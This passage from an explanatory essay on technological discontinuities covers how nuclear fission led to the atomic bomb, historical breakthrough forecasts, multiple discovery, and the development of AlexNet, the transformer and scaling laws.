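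Szilard did not know which element would do it; he suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. Richard Rhodes recounts in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) that Szilard wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to say there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. Two days earlier, the chemist Otto Hahn had written from Berlin to the physicist Lise Meitner about a strange result with uranium.

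Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and believed they had made radium. Radium behaves much like barium, so they added barium to carry the tiny amounts of new material out of solution. They could not then separate the two, because the new material was itself barium, whose nucleus is little more than half as heavy as uranium's. Meitner had led the physics side of this work until she fled Germany in July. Over Christmas in Sweden, she and her nephew Otto Frisch pictured the uranium nucleus as an unstable drop of liquid that a neutron could set wobbling until it split. They calculated that each split would release about 200 million electronvolts, about twenty million times the energy from an equal weight of TNT. Frisch detected the fragments in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939 and named the process fission. Later that month Szilard asked the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

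The experiment that revealed nuclear fission needed expert chemists but only modest equipment, and someone could have made the discovery much earlier. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and produced fission without recognising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but neither she nor anyone else followed up the idea.

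Physicists now needed to know whether fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Szilard borrowed $2,000, rented some radium as a neutron source and tested this with Walter Zinn at Columbia University in New York in March 1939. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, got a similar result with his own colleagues, as did Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. All three groups had sent off their findings by mid-March.

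### From $2,000 to $2 billion

An aeroplane can start as a kite, but an amount of uranium below the critical mass will not explode at all. Fewer than one in a hundred atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the lighter kind that can explode. The lighter and heavier kinds are chemically almost identical, so separating them required huge plants that exploited their slight difference in weight. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the nucleus, said in 1939 that separating them would mean turning the whole country into a factory. Edward Teller recalled that when Bohr later saw the American plants, he said the Americans had done just that.

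Some people expected a bomb to cost far less. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, estimated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was about a pound. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, but their mistake helped to persuade the British government that a bomb was practical. In 1941 a British committee put the cost of a separation plant at £5 million, then about $20 million. The American effort, the Manhattan Project, cost a hundred times as much and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. The American figure covers more work, because the project built reactors to make plutonium, a second bomb material, and tried several ways of separating uranium at once, whereas a small team would have had to choose one route.

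AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* cites estimates of $20 billion and $26 billion for the Manhattan Project in 2014 dollars. About 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the bomb materials, so very little paid for the discovery that nuclei split, or even for the design of the weapon.

The atomic bomb was the largest jump among the ten events in the survey of 38 trends. Its gain in energy per weight of explosive equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 years under other reasonable assumptions about the earlier trend. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

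The atomic bomb let one aeroplane carry far more explosive power than it could have carried in TNT, but a rough cost comparison shows no sign of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an extra bomb of the 1945 design cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,000. Dividing the whole cost of the project among the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison leaves out the casings and fuses of ordinary bombs.

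AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that America spent so much on the bomb so quickly because physicists could foresee a large jump from about 1939. Spending a small sum every year achieves little if nothing works until you have spent a fortune. On this view, government spending determined when the bomb arrived, but a few physicists had given the government its reason to spend.

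The two cases fit the earlier suggestion that size helps less in having an idea than in exploiting it. The Wrights could do both because every stage of their work was cheap. Szilard, Fermi and Frisch could afford the discovery but not the work of building the bomb, so they went to work for governments. For a new idea in AI, the comparable question is how large an experiment must be to show whether the idea works.

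### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the strongest general reason to think that breakthroughs are unpredictable. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict that growth. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". So nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

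In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and an axle, and in doing so invents it. A complete prediction of an idea contains the idea, so nobody can make one before the idea exists.

This argument is convincing, but it only rules out predicting an idea in full. Popper accepted that many other social predictions are possible. One can forecast that someone will solve a problem without knowing how, or work out what would follow if a missing piece were found. Szilard did the latter. He described an element that would release two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and said what it would make possible, five years before anyone found one. He could not say which element it would be or when it would be found.

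Once people have the idea behind a technology, they can sometimes forecast even a sudden event closely. In late 1942 Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago by stacking graphite and uranium in layers. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew, and Fermi predicted almost exactly the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. Grace points out that people who compare AI to nuclear weapons have this jump in mind, from an inert pile to a reactive one, rather than the jump in explosive power. The average number of new fissions caused by each fission, *k*, rose smoothly as the team added layers, and the pile changed abruptly when *k* passed 1.

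### Three famous bad forecasts

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event before AGI will make it socially safe for everyone to admit that AGI is close. Grace (2021) reads this as a claim about common knowledge and embarrassment, but the argument rests partly on a claim about forecasting. Yudkowsky holds that major inventions often seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who will make them. Not seeing how to do something, he says, feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. His evidence includes remarks by Wilbur Wright, Rutherford and Fermi, and all three examples need some correction.

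Yudkowsky writes that Wilbur Wright told Orville in 1901 that flight was fifty years away. In a later speech, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*, Wilbur admitted saying this. But in another account, reproduced in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur remembered predicting that it "would not be within our lifetime", and Orville remembered a thousand years. All three versions are recollections, so the number is unreliable. The pessimism was surely real, but it was brief. Wilbur made the remark after a discouraging summer of gliding, and within weeks the brothers were building their wind tunnel. They applied for a patent in March 1903, nine months before they flew.

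Rutherford was talking about the methods of 1933, in which physicists fired particles at atoms and very few of them hit a nucleus. Yudkowsky says he was talking about fission, but nobody discovered fission until 1938. Rutherford was right that the methods of 1933 used far more energy than they released, but he was wrong to generalise from them. He may not have believed the general claim himself. The historian John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford had privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on atomic energy, and that his public dismissal of it was deliberately misleading.

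According to Szilard's memoirs, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" in early 1939, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he answered ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if people might die of it. Within weeks Fermi was helping to measure the neutrons. Yudkowsky restates Fermi's answer as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible, which is arithmetically correct but gives a rather different impression from "ten per cent". Yudkowsky also recalls a later forecast by Fermi of fifty years, but admits that he has lost the source, so it should not count.

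Still, each man underrated something that he or others soon achieved. Outsiders did worse. FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes the *Washington Post* as saying in 1897 that it is a fact that man can't fly. In October 1903 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in print that a flying machine would drop as soon as it stopped. Even after the Wrights were flying for minutes at a time beside a public road, the Dayton newspapers printed almost nothing about the flights. "We just didn't believe it," a former city editor told Kelly. This fits Yudkowsky's point that the best-informed people determine when an invention arrives, while most forecasts come from people who know much less.

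The examples cannot show how often such forecasts fail, because people remember them for having failed. Yudkowsky concedes that others had said "fifty years" much earlier and been right. He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers, which is better evidence of confusion. One group was asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every occupation, and its combined answer was 121. Another group, asked about every task, said 44. A reader noted that the first group had already estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, which may have pushed its last answer further out. Either way, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending on how the question is asked deserve little trust.

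A forecast of a long wait can also be fair and still look foolish if the invention arrives soon afterwards. Another reader compared the problem to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If an invention has a 1-in-20 chance of arriving each year, an honest forecaster will keep expecting it in 20 years until it arrives, although it always has about a 10% chance of arriving within the next two. The forecaster would be wrong to say "not for 20 years" instead of "in 20 years on average".

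The die is a good model of Szilard's search for an element, because each failure taught him little about where to look next. It is a poor model of the Wrights' work after 1901. They knew they needed lift, control and power, and they had the first two by the end of 1902. Anyone who had followed their experiments closely could have forecast a much shorter wait than Major Macomb did a year later, after watching a different project.

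### Several people at once

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. Such duplication would be rare if great inventions depended mainly on a few exceptional people. Ogburn and Thomas argued that talented people are always present in roughly the same proportion, so the timing of a discovery depends mainly on whether earlier work has supplied its parts.

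Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He thought that scientific discoveries were normally made by more than one person independently, and that they often seemed unique only because rivals dropped their work after reading someone else's result. He still saw a role for genius. Lord Kelvin, for example, made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, so it would have taken many lesser scientists to replace him.

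Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries in detail. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared their counts with pure luck. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 ripe apples at random. The number of apples that exactly *n* people reach for is about

1,000 × *e*⁻¹ ÷ *n*!

where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! means 1 × 2 × … × *n*.

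| Independent discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The fit is close except in the last row. In the same model, 368 apples each go to a single person and another 368 go to nobody. So even with many cases of simultaneous discovery, more than a third of the discoveries possible at a given time could go unmade for a while, as fission did between 1934 and 1938.

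The lists also often count discoveries as the same when they were only similar. Kuhn examined twelve people credited with discovering the conservation of energy and found that few of them had said quite the same thing. Three groups working on neutrons in March 1939 did measure the same quantity. But they were all responding to the news from Berlin that fission had been discovered, so their agreement shows how predictable the next step was, not that the discovery of fission itself had been due.

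For flight, the individuals seem to have mattered more. Wilbur Wright flew a full circle in September 1904. Nobody in Europe did so until Henri Farman in January 1908, even though Octave Chanute, an engineer who had visited the Wrights' camp, had described their gliders in Paris in 1903. Without the Wrights, controlled flight would probably have come at least three years later. The brothers then wasted much of their lead. According to Invention & Technology, they didn't fly from the end of 1905 until 1908 because they didn't want to show anyone the machine before they had patents and contracts to sell it.

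## AlexNet, 2012: a university team overturns computer vision

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, entered their program, AlexNet, in a yearly contest for recognising objects in photographs. It made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up. Unlike the Wrights, they published their method and code that same year, and a year later most of their rivals were using the same kind of program.

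### A thousand categories, five guesses

The contest, which started in 2010, took its photographs from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2006. Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Li went against conventional wisdom in wanting pictures for every noun in English, and paid online gig workers to label them. By 2009 ImageNet was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier collection. Contest entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld.

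Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed both a strawberry and an apple. A program could therefore name something that really was in the picture and still be marked wrong. To reduce this problem, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain, the organisers allowed five guesses:

top-5 error = photographs whose label is not among the five guesses ÷ all photographs

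Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. The better human annotator in one comparison had an error of 5.1%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*.

Before 2012 the leading programs worked in stages, most of which people had designed by hand. A program first described many small patches of a photograph, for instance by the directions of the edges in each. It then combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers, often a Fisher vector, which records how the patches differ from a statistical model of typical patches. Finally, a simple classifier scored each category by multiplying every number by a weight and adding up the results. This was the only stage that learned from the labels. Oxford's entry for 2012 described each photograph with two Fisher vectors of about 135,000 numbers each, according to the team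 descriptions published by ImageNet (2012).

A team led by the electronics company NEC won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%. In 2012 the best program of the older kind, from the University of Tokyo, had an error rate of 26.2%, while AlexNet's was 16.4%. The AlexNet paper's abstract gives 15.3%, but that figure is for a version trained on extra photographs, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison.

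### Eight layers on two graphics cards

AlexNet is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, which has 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters in eight layers. It learned every stage of the task from the labelled photographs.

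AlexNet takes as input a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. Its first five layers are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of weights, called filters, across their input. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving four pixels at a time. A filter gives a large output wherever the pixels match its pattern. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, the first layer has only about 35,000 weights. Later convolutional layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to more complicated patterns. In the last three layers, every neuron is connected to all the neurons in the layer before, and the final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

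Training used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how each weight should change. With the usual types of neuron this was slow. Their output, for example tanh(*x*), levels off when the input *x* is large, so a change in a weight makes almost no difference and the neuron nearly stops learning. AlexNet's neurons, called rectified linear units, instead compute

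*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*)

which does not level off for positive inputs. In a test on a smaller network, this change made training six times faster.

A network with 60 million parameters can also memorise its training photographs without learning anything that helps with new ones. To reduce this risk, the team trained the network on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, though the copies were very similar. The team also used dropout, which gave each neuron in two of the last three layers a 50% chance of being switched off for each photograph during training, so no neuron could depend on particular others. During testing, all the neurons were on, with their outputs halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

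The network did not fit in one graphics card's three gigabytes of memory, so Krizhevsky put half the neurons on each of two cards and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days. An ordinary processor would have needed well over a month, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*.

Some of the gain came from small refinements. Using two graphics cards instead of one cut the error by 1.2 percentage points, balancing the outputs of neighbouring filters cut it by another 1.2, and changing how the network summarised those outputs cut it by 0.3. These add up to 2.7 points, but AlexNet beat the 2010 contest's winner by about 11 points on that year's photographs. Most of its lead therefore probably came from training a large, deep network on a lot of data.

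That basic approach was old. Hinton and two colleagues had shown in 1986 that backpropagation, a method they had rediscovered, could train networks with several layers. Yann LeCun, who worked with Hinton in Toronto soon afterwards, used backpropagation to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. Running such networks on graphics cards was not new either. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests that way, but on smaller datasets.

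The newer ingredients were ImageNet, dropout and CUDA, the software that Nvidia released in 2007 to make its graphics chips easier to program for work other than graphics. Someone also had to want to combine them. Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky, who had already written fast code for a much smaller set of images, to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky then spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. Hinton told Hsu that Sutskever "thought we should do it" and Krizhevsky "made it work". If AlexNet had one new idea, it was that an old method would win once it had enough data and compute.

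### Three years early, or twelve

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 points from 2011 to 2012. At 2.4 points a year, the second fall would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years early.

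How early AlexNet was depends on the scale. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also measured progress by the logarithm of the error and by its reciprocal (1 ÷ error), which give more weight to improvements at low error rates. AlexNet was four years early on the logarithmic scale and six years early on the reciprocal scale.

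A bigger problem is that the past trend comes from only two numbers, the winning scores of 2010 and 2011. If the 2011 winner had scored 27.2% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been almost ten years early even on the plain scale. The rate of 2.4 points a year is also arguably too fast, because the older methods set no new record in 2012 and so took two years to make those 2.4 points of progress. The last column below uses half that rate.

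| Scale | Years early, AI Impacts | Years early at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 3 | 7 |
| Logarithm of error | 4 | 9 |
| Reciprocal of error | 6 | 12 |

The figures in the last column may be exaggerated, because the 2012 contest was possibly a little harder. Xerox's team reported that its new training strategy had improved results by about 2% on practice photographs, yet its error rate in the contest rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. There is too little data to say whether AlexNet passed the ten-year mark, but none of these calculations puts it near a hundred years.

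AlexNet's improvement also looks less exceptional beside those that followed. AlexNet cut the record error by 36%. The 2013 winner, a start-up called Clarifai, cut it by another 29%, to 11.7%, and the 2014 winner, from Google, almost halved it, a larger proportional improvement than AlexNet's. AlexNet mattered more because it started the faster trend. This fits the survey of 38 trends, in which jumps tended to come with changes in the rate of progress.

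Methods changed far more abruptly than scores did. Only one of the six teams in 2012 used a deep neural network. Russakovsky and colleagues report that 24 teams entered in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. One team from Singapore tried both approaches. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists an error rate of 22.4% for its traditional program and 13.0% for its best entry, which built on AlexNet. So the older methods were still improving fairly quickly when most teams abandoned them.

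The switch took longer in some areas. Krizhevsky presented the results at a conference in Florence in October 2012, and Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were unconvinced, though LeCun called the results a turning point. The 2013 winner in a harder task, finding every object in a picture, still relied on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to rescore its results. Computer science as a whole did not narrow around the new approach until after 2017, according to Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*.

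### Who else could have built it

Almost any laboratory could have afforded AlexNet. Its two graphics cards cost about $500 each when new, and the total was roughly what the Wrights spent on their experiments, without adjusting for inflation. The computer stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. In a December 2025 conversation with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, Hinton joked that the group had paid for the cards and Krizhevsky's parents for the electricity, according to TeamDay's summary, *Hinton & Jeff Dean*.

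Large companies had entered the contest and won it twice, but with the older methods. IBM entered in 2010 with a university partner and got 70% of the photographs wrong. Four of the six teams in 2012 came from universities, so a university winner was not very surprising. It is more surprising that nobody else entered a deep neural network, since ImageNet had appeared three years earlier and DanNet one year earlier.

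Most researchers had a reasonable excuse for not adopting neural networks sooner. AI researchers had largely rejected them by the early 1970s, because simple networks were too limited and nobody had a good way to train deeper ones. Cognitive scientists revived them in the 1980s, but they still did not consistently beat other methods. With only tens of thousands of training images, a large network would mostly have memorised them, while hand-designed features worked well on small datasets. Nobody could produce the evidence that would have changed researchers' minds without a large dataset and enough compute. After 2009 the excuse was weaker, and habit probably explains more of the delay.

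Some people at rich companies did believe in neural networks. Earlier in 2012 Google had trained one with about a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores, though mainly to find patterns in unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Google's Jeff Dean had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with many processors at once. TeamDay reports that he now thinks it was "a huge mistake" not to make the networks bigger as he added processors. Even Hinton said he did not fully understand until 2014 how reliably bigger models work better.

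The minority survived on modest, long-term funding. Hinton had a post at the University of Toronto from 1987, and from 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small network of like-minded researchers under his direction. Google had given his group $600,000, according to Global Venturing. BlackBerry's maker turned down Hinton's offer to provide better speech recognition for free, saying it wasn't interested in speech recognition.

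Companies were bidding for the team within months of the contest. Hinton and his students had formed a company, DNNresearch, with three employees and no products, because a buyer would pay far more for a company than for three new staff. They auctioned it in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) lists the bidders as Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up. Bidding rose from Baidu's first offer of $12 million to $44 million from Google, according to Aibrary's summary of Metz's book. The university announced the sale in March 2013, five months after the contest. By 2015, technology giants were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to the Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

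Google missed the breakthrough but acquired the team behind it within half a year. Hinton's reason for joining also fits the view that size helps a company more with exploiting ideas than with having them. In AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), he said he wanted to "see what we can do with very large-scale computation."

It is harder to say what AlexNet implies for small teams now. Dive into Deep Learning estimates its training compute as

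10⁹ multiply-adds per photograph × 2 operations each × 3 × 1.2 million photographs × 90 passes ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

where the 3 allows for working backwards through the network as well as forwards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a level that leading models passed several years ago. That is about 15 million times AlexNet's total, and Krizhevsky's two cards would need more than 200,000 years to do it.

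A small team can test a new idea without training a leading model, so its chances are better than the totals suggest. In 2012, the same model did both. AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards, showed that the idea worked and beat every other program on the largest public test in the field. A small team today can usually show only that its idea works on a small model, which leaves it closer to the position of DanNet's team. DanNet used much the same idea in 2011 and won four contests, but most vision researchers did not change their methods until AlexNet repeated that success on ImageNet.

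## The transformer, 2017 to 2022: invented at Google, exploited first by OpenAI

The transformer was invented at Google, one of the richest companies in the world, but its inventors trained their best model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. Three years later OpenAI, a far smaller company, trained GPT-3, which used the same basic design, with more than ten thousand times as much compute. OpenAI was also the first to build a famous product on the transformer, whereas AlexNet's team had won with its own idea.

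### One word at a time

Before 2017 the leading neural translation programs were recurrent networks. A recurrent network takes in a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a list of numbers called the hidden state. At word *t* it computes

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ stands for the current word and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the summary so far. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which was better at retaining information over many steps. In the usual arrangement, one network turned the whole sentence into a single list of numbers, and a second network produced the translation from that list.

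Dzmitry Bahdanau, at Jacobs University Bremen, and KyungHyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, at the University of Montreal, suspected that the single list was a bottleneck, since a sentence of fifty words had to fit into the same space as a sentence of five. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept one list for every word of the original. For each word of the translation, their program gives every original word a score for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the lists:

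weight of word *j* = exp(score of *j*) ÷ (the sum of exp(score) over all words)

This method is called attention. If three words have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 84%, 11% and 4%. The program learns how to score words by training on translations, so nobody has to specify which words correspond. When it translated "European Economic Area" into French, which reverses the order, the largest weights moved backwards through the three English words.

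Translation researchers measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a program's output overlaps with human translations. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, and it helped most with long sentences. In a sentence about doctors' rights to admit patients, one network without attention mistranslated a doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health. An older program that translated phrase by phrase still scored higher, at 33.3, although the attention network, after longer training, did slightly better on sentences without unfamiliar words.

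Adding attention to a recurrent network did not make it faster. The network still had to compute its summaries one after another, so fifty words took fifty steps, and a graphics chip that could do thousands of calculations at once was partly idle.

### Eight people and eight chips

At Google, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed getting rid of recurrence and relying on attention alone. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, called the resulting design the transformer. In a transformer, the words of a sentence attend to each other. The program computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies a word's query by every word's key to get the scores, and uses the weights to average the values:

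Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*) *V*

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, softmax is the step that turns scores into weights, and *d* is the length of a query. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

The chip can process the whole sentence at once, as a few large multiplications, because the calculation for one word doesn't depend on the result for another. For a sentence of *n* words, each described by *d* numbers, a layer of attention takes roughly *n*²*d* operations and a recurrent layer *nd*². With 50 words and 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. With more than 512 words it needs more than a recurrent layer does, which is why long documents still took a lot of computation. The parallel processing helps mainly in training, when the correct translation is already available,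 because the finished model still produces its output one word at a time.

The team had eight members, including Aidan Gomez of the University of Toronto, who did the work while at Google. They trained a base model in 12 hours and a larger one in 3.5 days, both on eight Nvidia P100 chips.

| Program | English–German BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
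| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Several ConvS2S models combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat the best earlier combination of models while using less than a twentieth as much compute. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) explains that a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware included the translation model GNMT only to represent recurrent networks.

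Training the big transformer took about 35 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an amount still within reach of many university laboratories. The whole search took more compute than the final runs alone, because the team tried many versions that it did not use. The paper reports 18 variations on the base model, which at half a day each would have taken about nine days on the same machine, and the team also tried others.

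Whether translation quality jumped depends on which earlier results the transformer is compared with. The best single models' scores rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.0 in January 2017, and at that pace the transformer's 28.4 in June was only about seven weeks early. Scores for combinations of models had barely risen, from 26.30 to 26.36 in eight months, and at that pace the transformer was more than twenty years early. Each trend is based on only two points, so neither estimate is reliable. The improvement in speed is clearer, and it mattered more later.

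Other researchers were also working on related ideas. Attention was three years old, and several groups had already used forms of self-attention, usually alongside a recurrent network. ConvS2S and another convolutional design, ByteNet, were also meant to avoid step-by-step processing. Without the Google team, someone else would probably have built something like the transformer within a few years.

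### From translation to GPT-3

Vaswani and colleagues saw that their design had uses beyond translation. They tested it on grammatical analysis, where it did well with little adjustment, and planned to try images, audio and video. Their stated plans did not include a huge model that learns general skills by predicting text.

OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the model used the half of the transformer that produces text, in 12 layers, and was trained to predict the next word. Google's BERT, a transformer for analysing text, appeared the same year and started a "gold rush" of ever larger models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) traces the growth of language models from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. GPT-3, the OpenAI model the paper introduced, had 175 billion.

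OpenAI had a reason to expect that this would pay. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that pretraining loss fell smoothly as models, data and compute grew. With the best use of compute *C*, they found

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11%. The exact shape of the network, such as its depth, hardly mattered. A company could therefore estimate what loss it would get before it paid for a large model.

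GPT-3 used nearly the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2. Its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. The machine used in the 2017 paper would have needed about 130 years to do the same training. GPT-3's pretraining loss departed only slightly from the earlier trend, extending it by another two orders of magnitude of compute, so the large increase in spending brought no sudden improvement in loss.

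Its abilities were harder to forecast. Given a few examples in its input, GPT-3 could attempt a new task with no further training. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, other researchers had seen only a 1.5-point gain from doubling model size, and had argued that making models orders of magnitude larger was "not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the record from 68% to 86%. But on a set of real questions that people had asked, a much smaller program that could look up documents did better, getting 44.5% right to GPT-3's 30%.

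### A shared mistake about size and data

Kaplan and colleagues had also advised developers to use extra compute mostly to train bigger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice, and they trained most large models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

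Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was a mistake. Working at DeepMind, then Google's sister company, they trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance in three ways, all of which implied that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. One of the three used the formula

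loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ *N*^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ *D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. The others are the penalties for a limited model and limited data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 |
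| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 |

By this formula, a better-balanced model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on a large range of tests, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where it scored more than seven percentage points higher.

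The mistake arose partly from how Kaplan's team measured short training runs. A training program normally makes smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run. The team used the same schedule for shrinking these adjustments in every run and read off losses along the way, so short runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of the team's models were also very small.

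The new rule of thumb was about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is best only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now use far more tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run for millions of users.

### Taking the improvements apart

How much of the progress in language models came from a few big ideas, and how much from many small ones? Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, released in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where this algorithmic progress came from.

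They first removed innovations individually, a method known as ablation. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component for an older or alternative version, retuned the size of the training steps, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most components saved little compute. The gains ranged from under 5% for the schedule of training steps to 87% for moving the operation that keeps the network's numbers in a stable range.

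The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together with the gain from replacing LSTMs, they implied a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Even with generous estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, the total gain at this small scale stayed below 100-fold.

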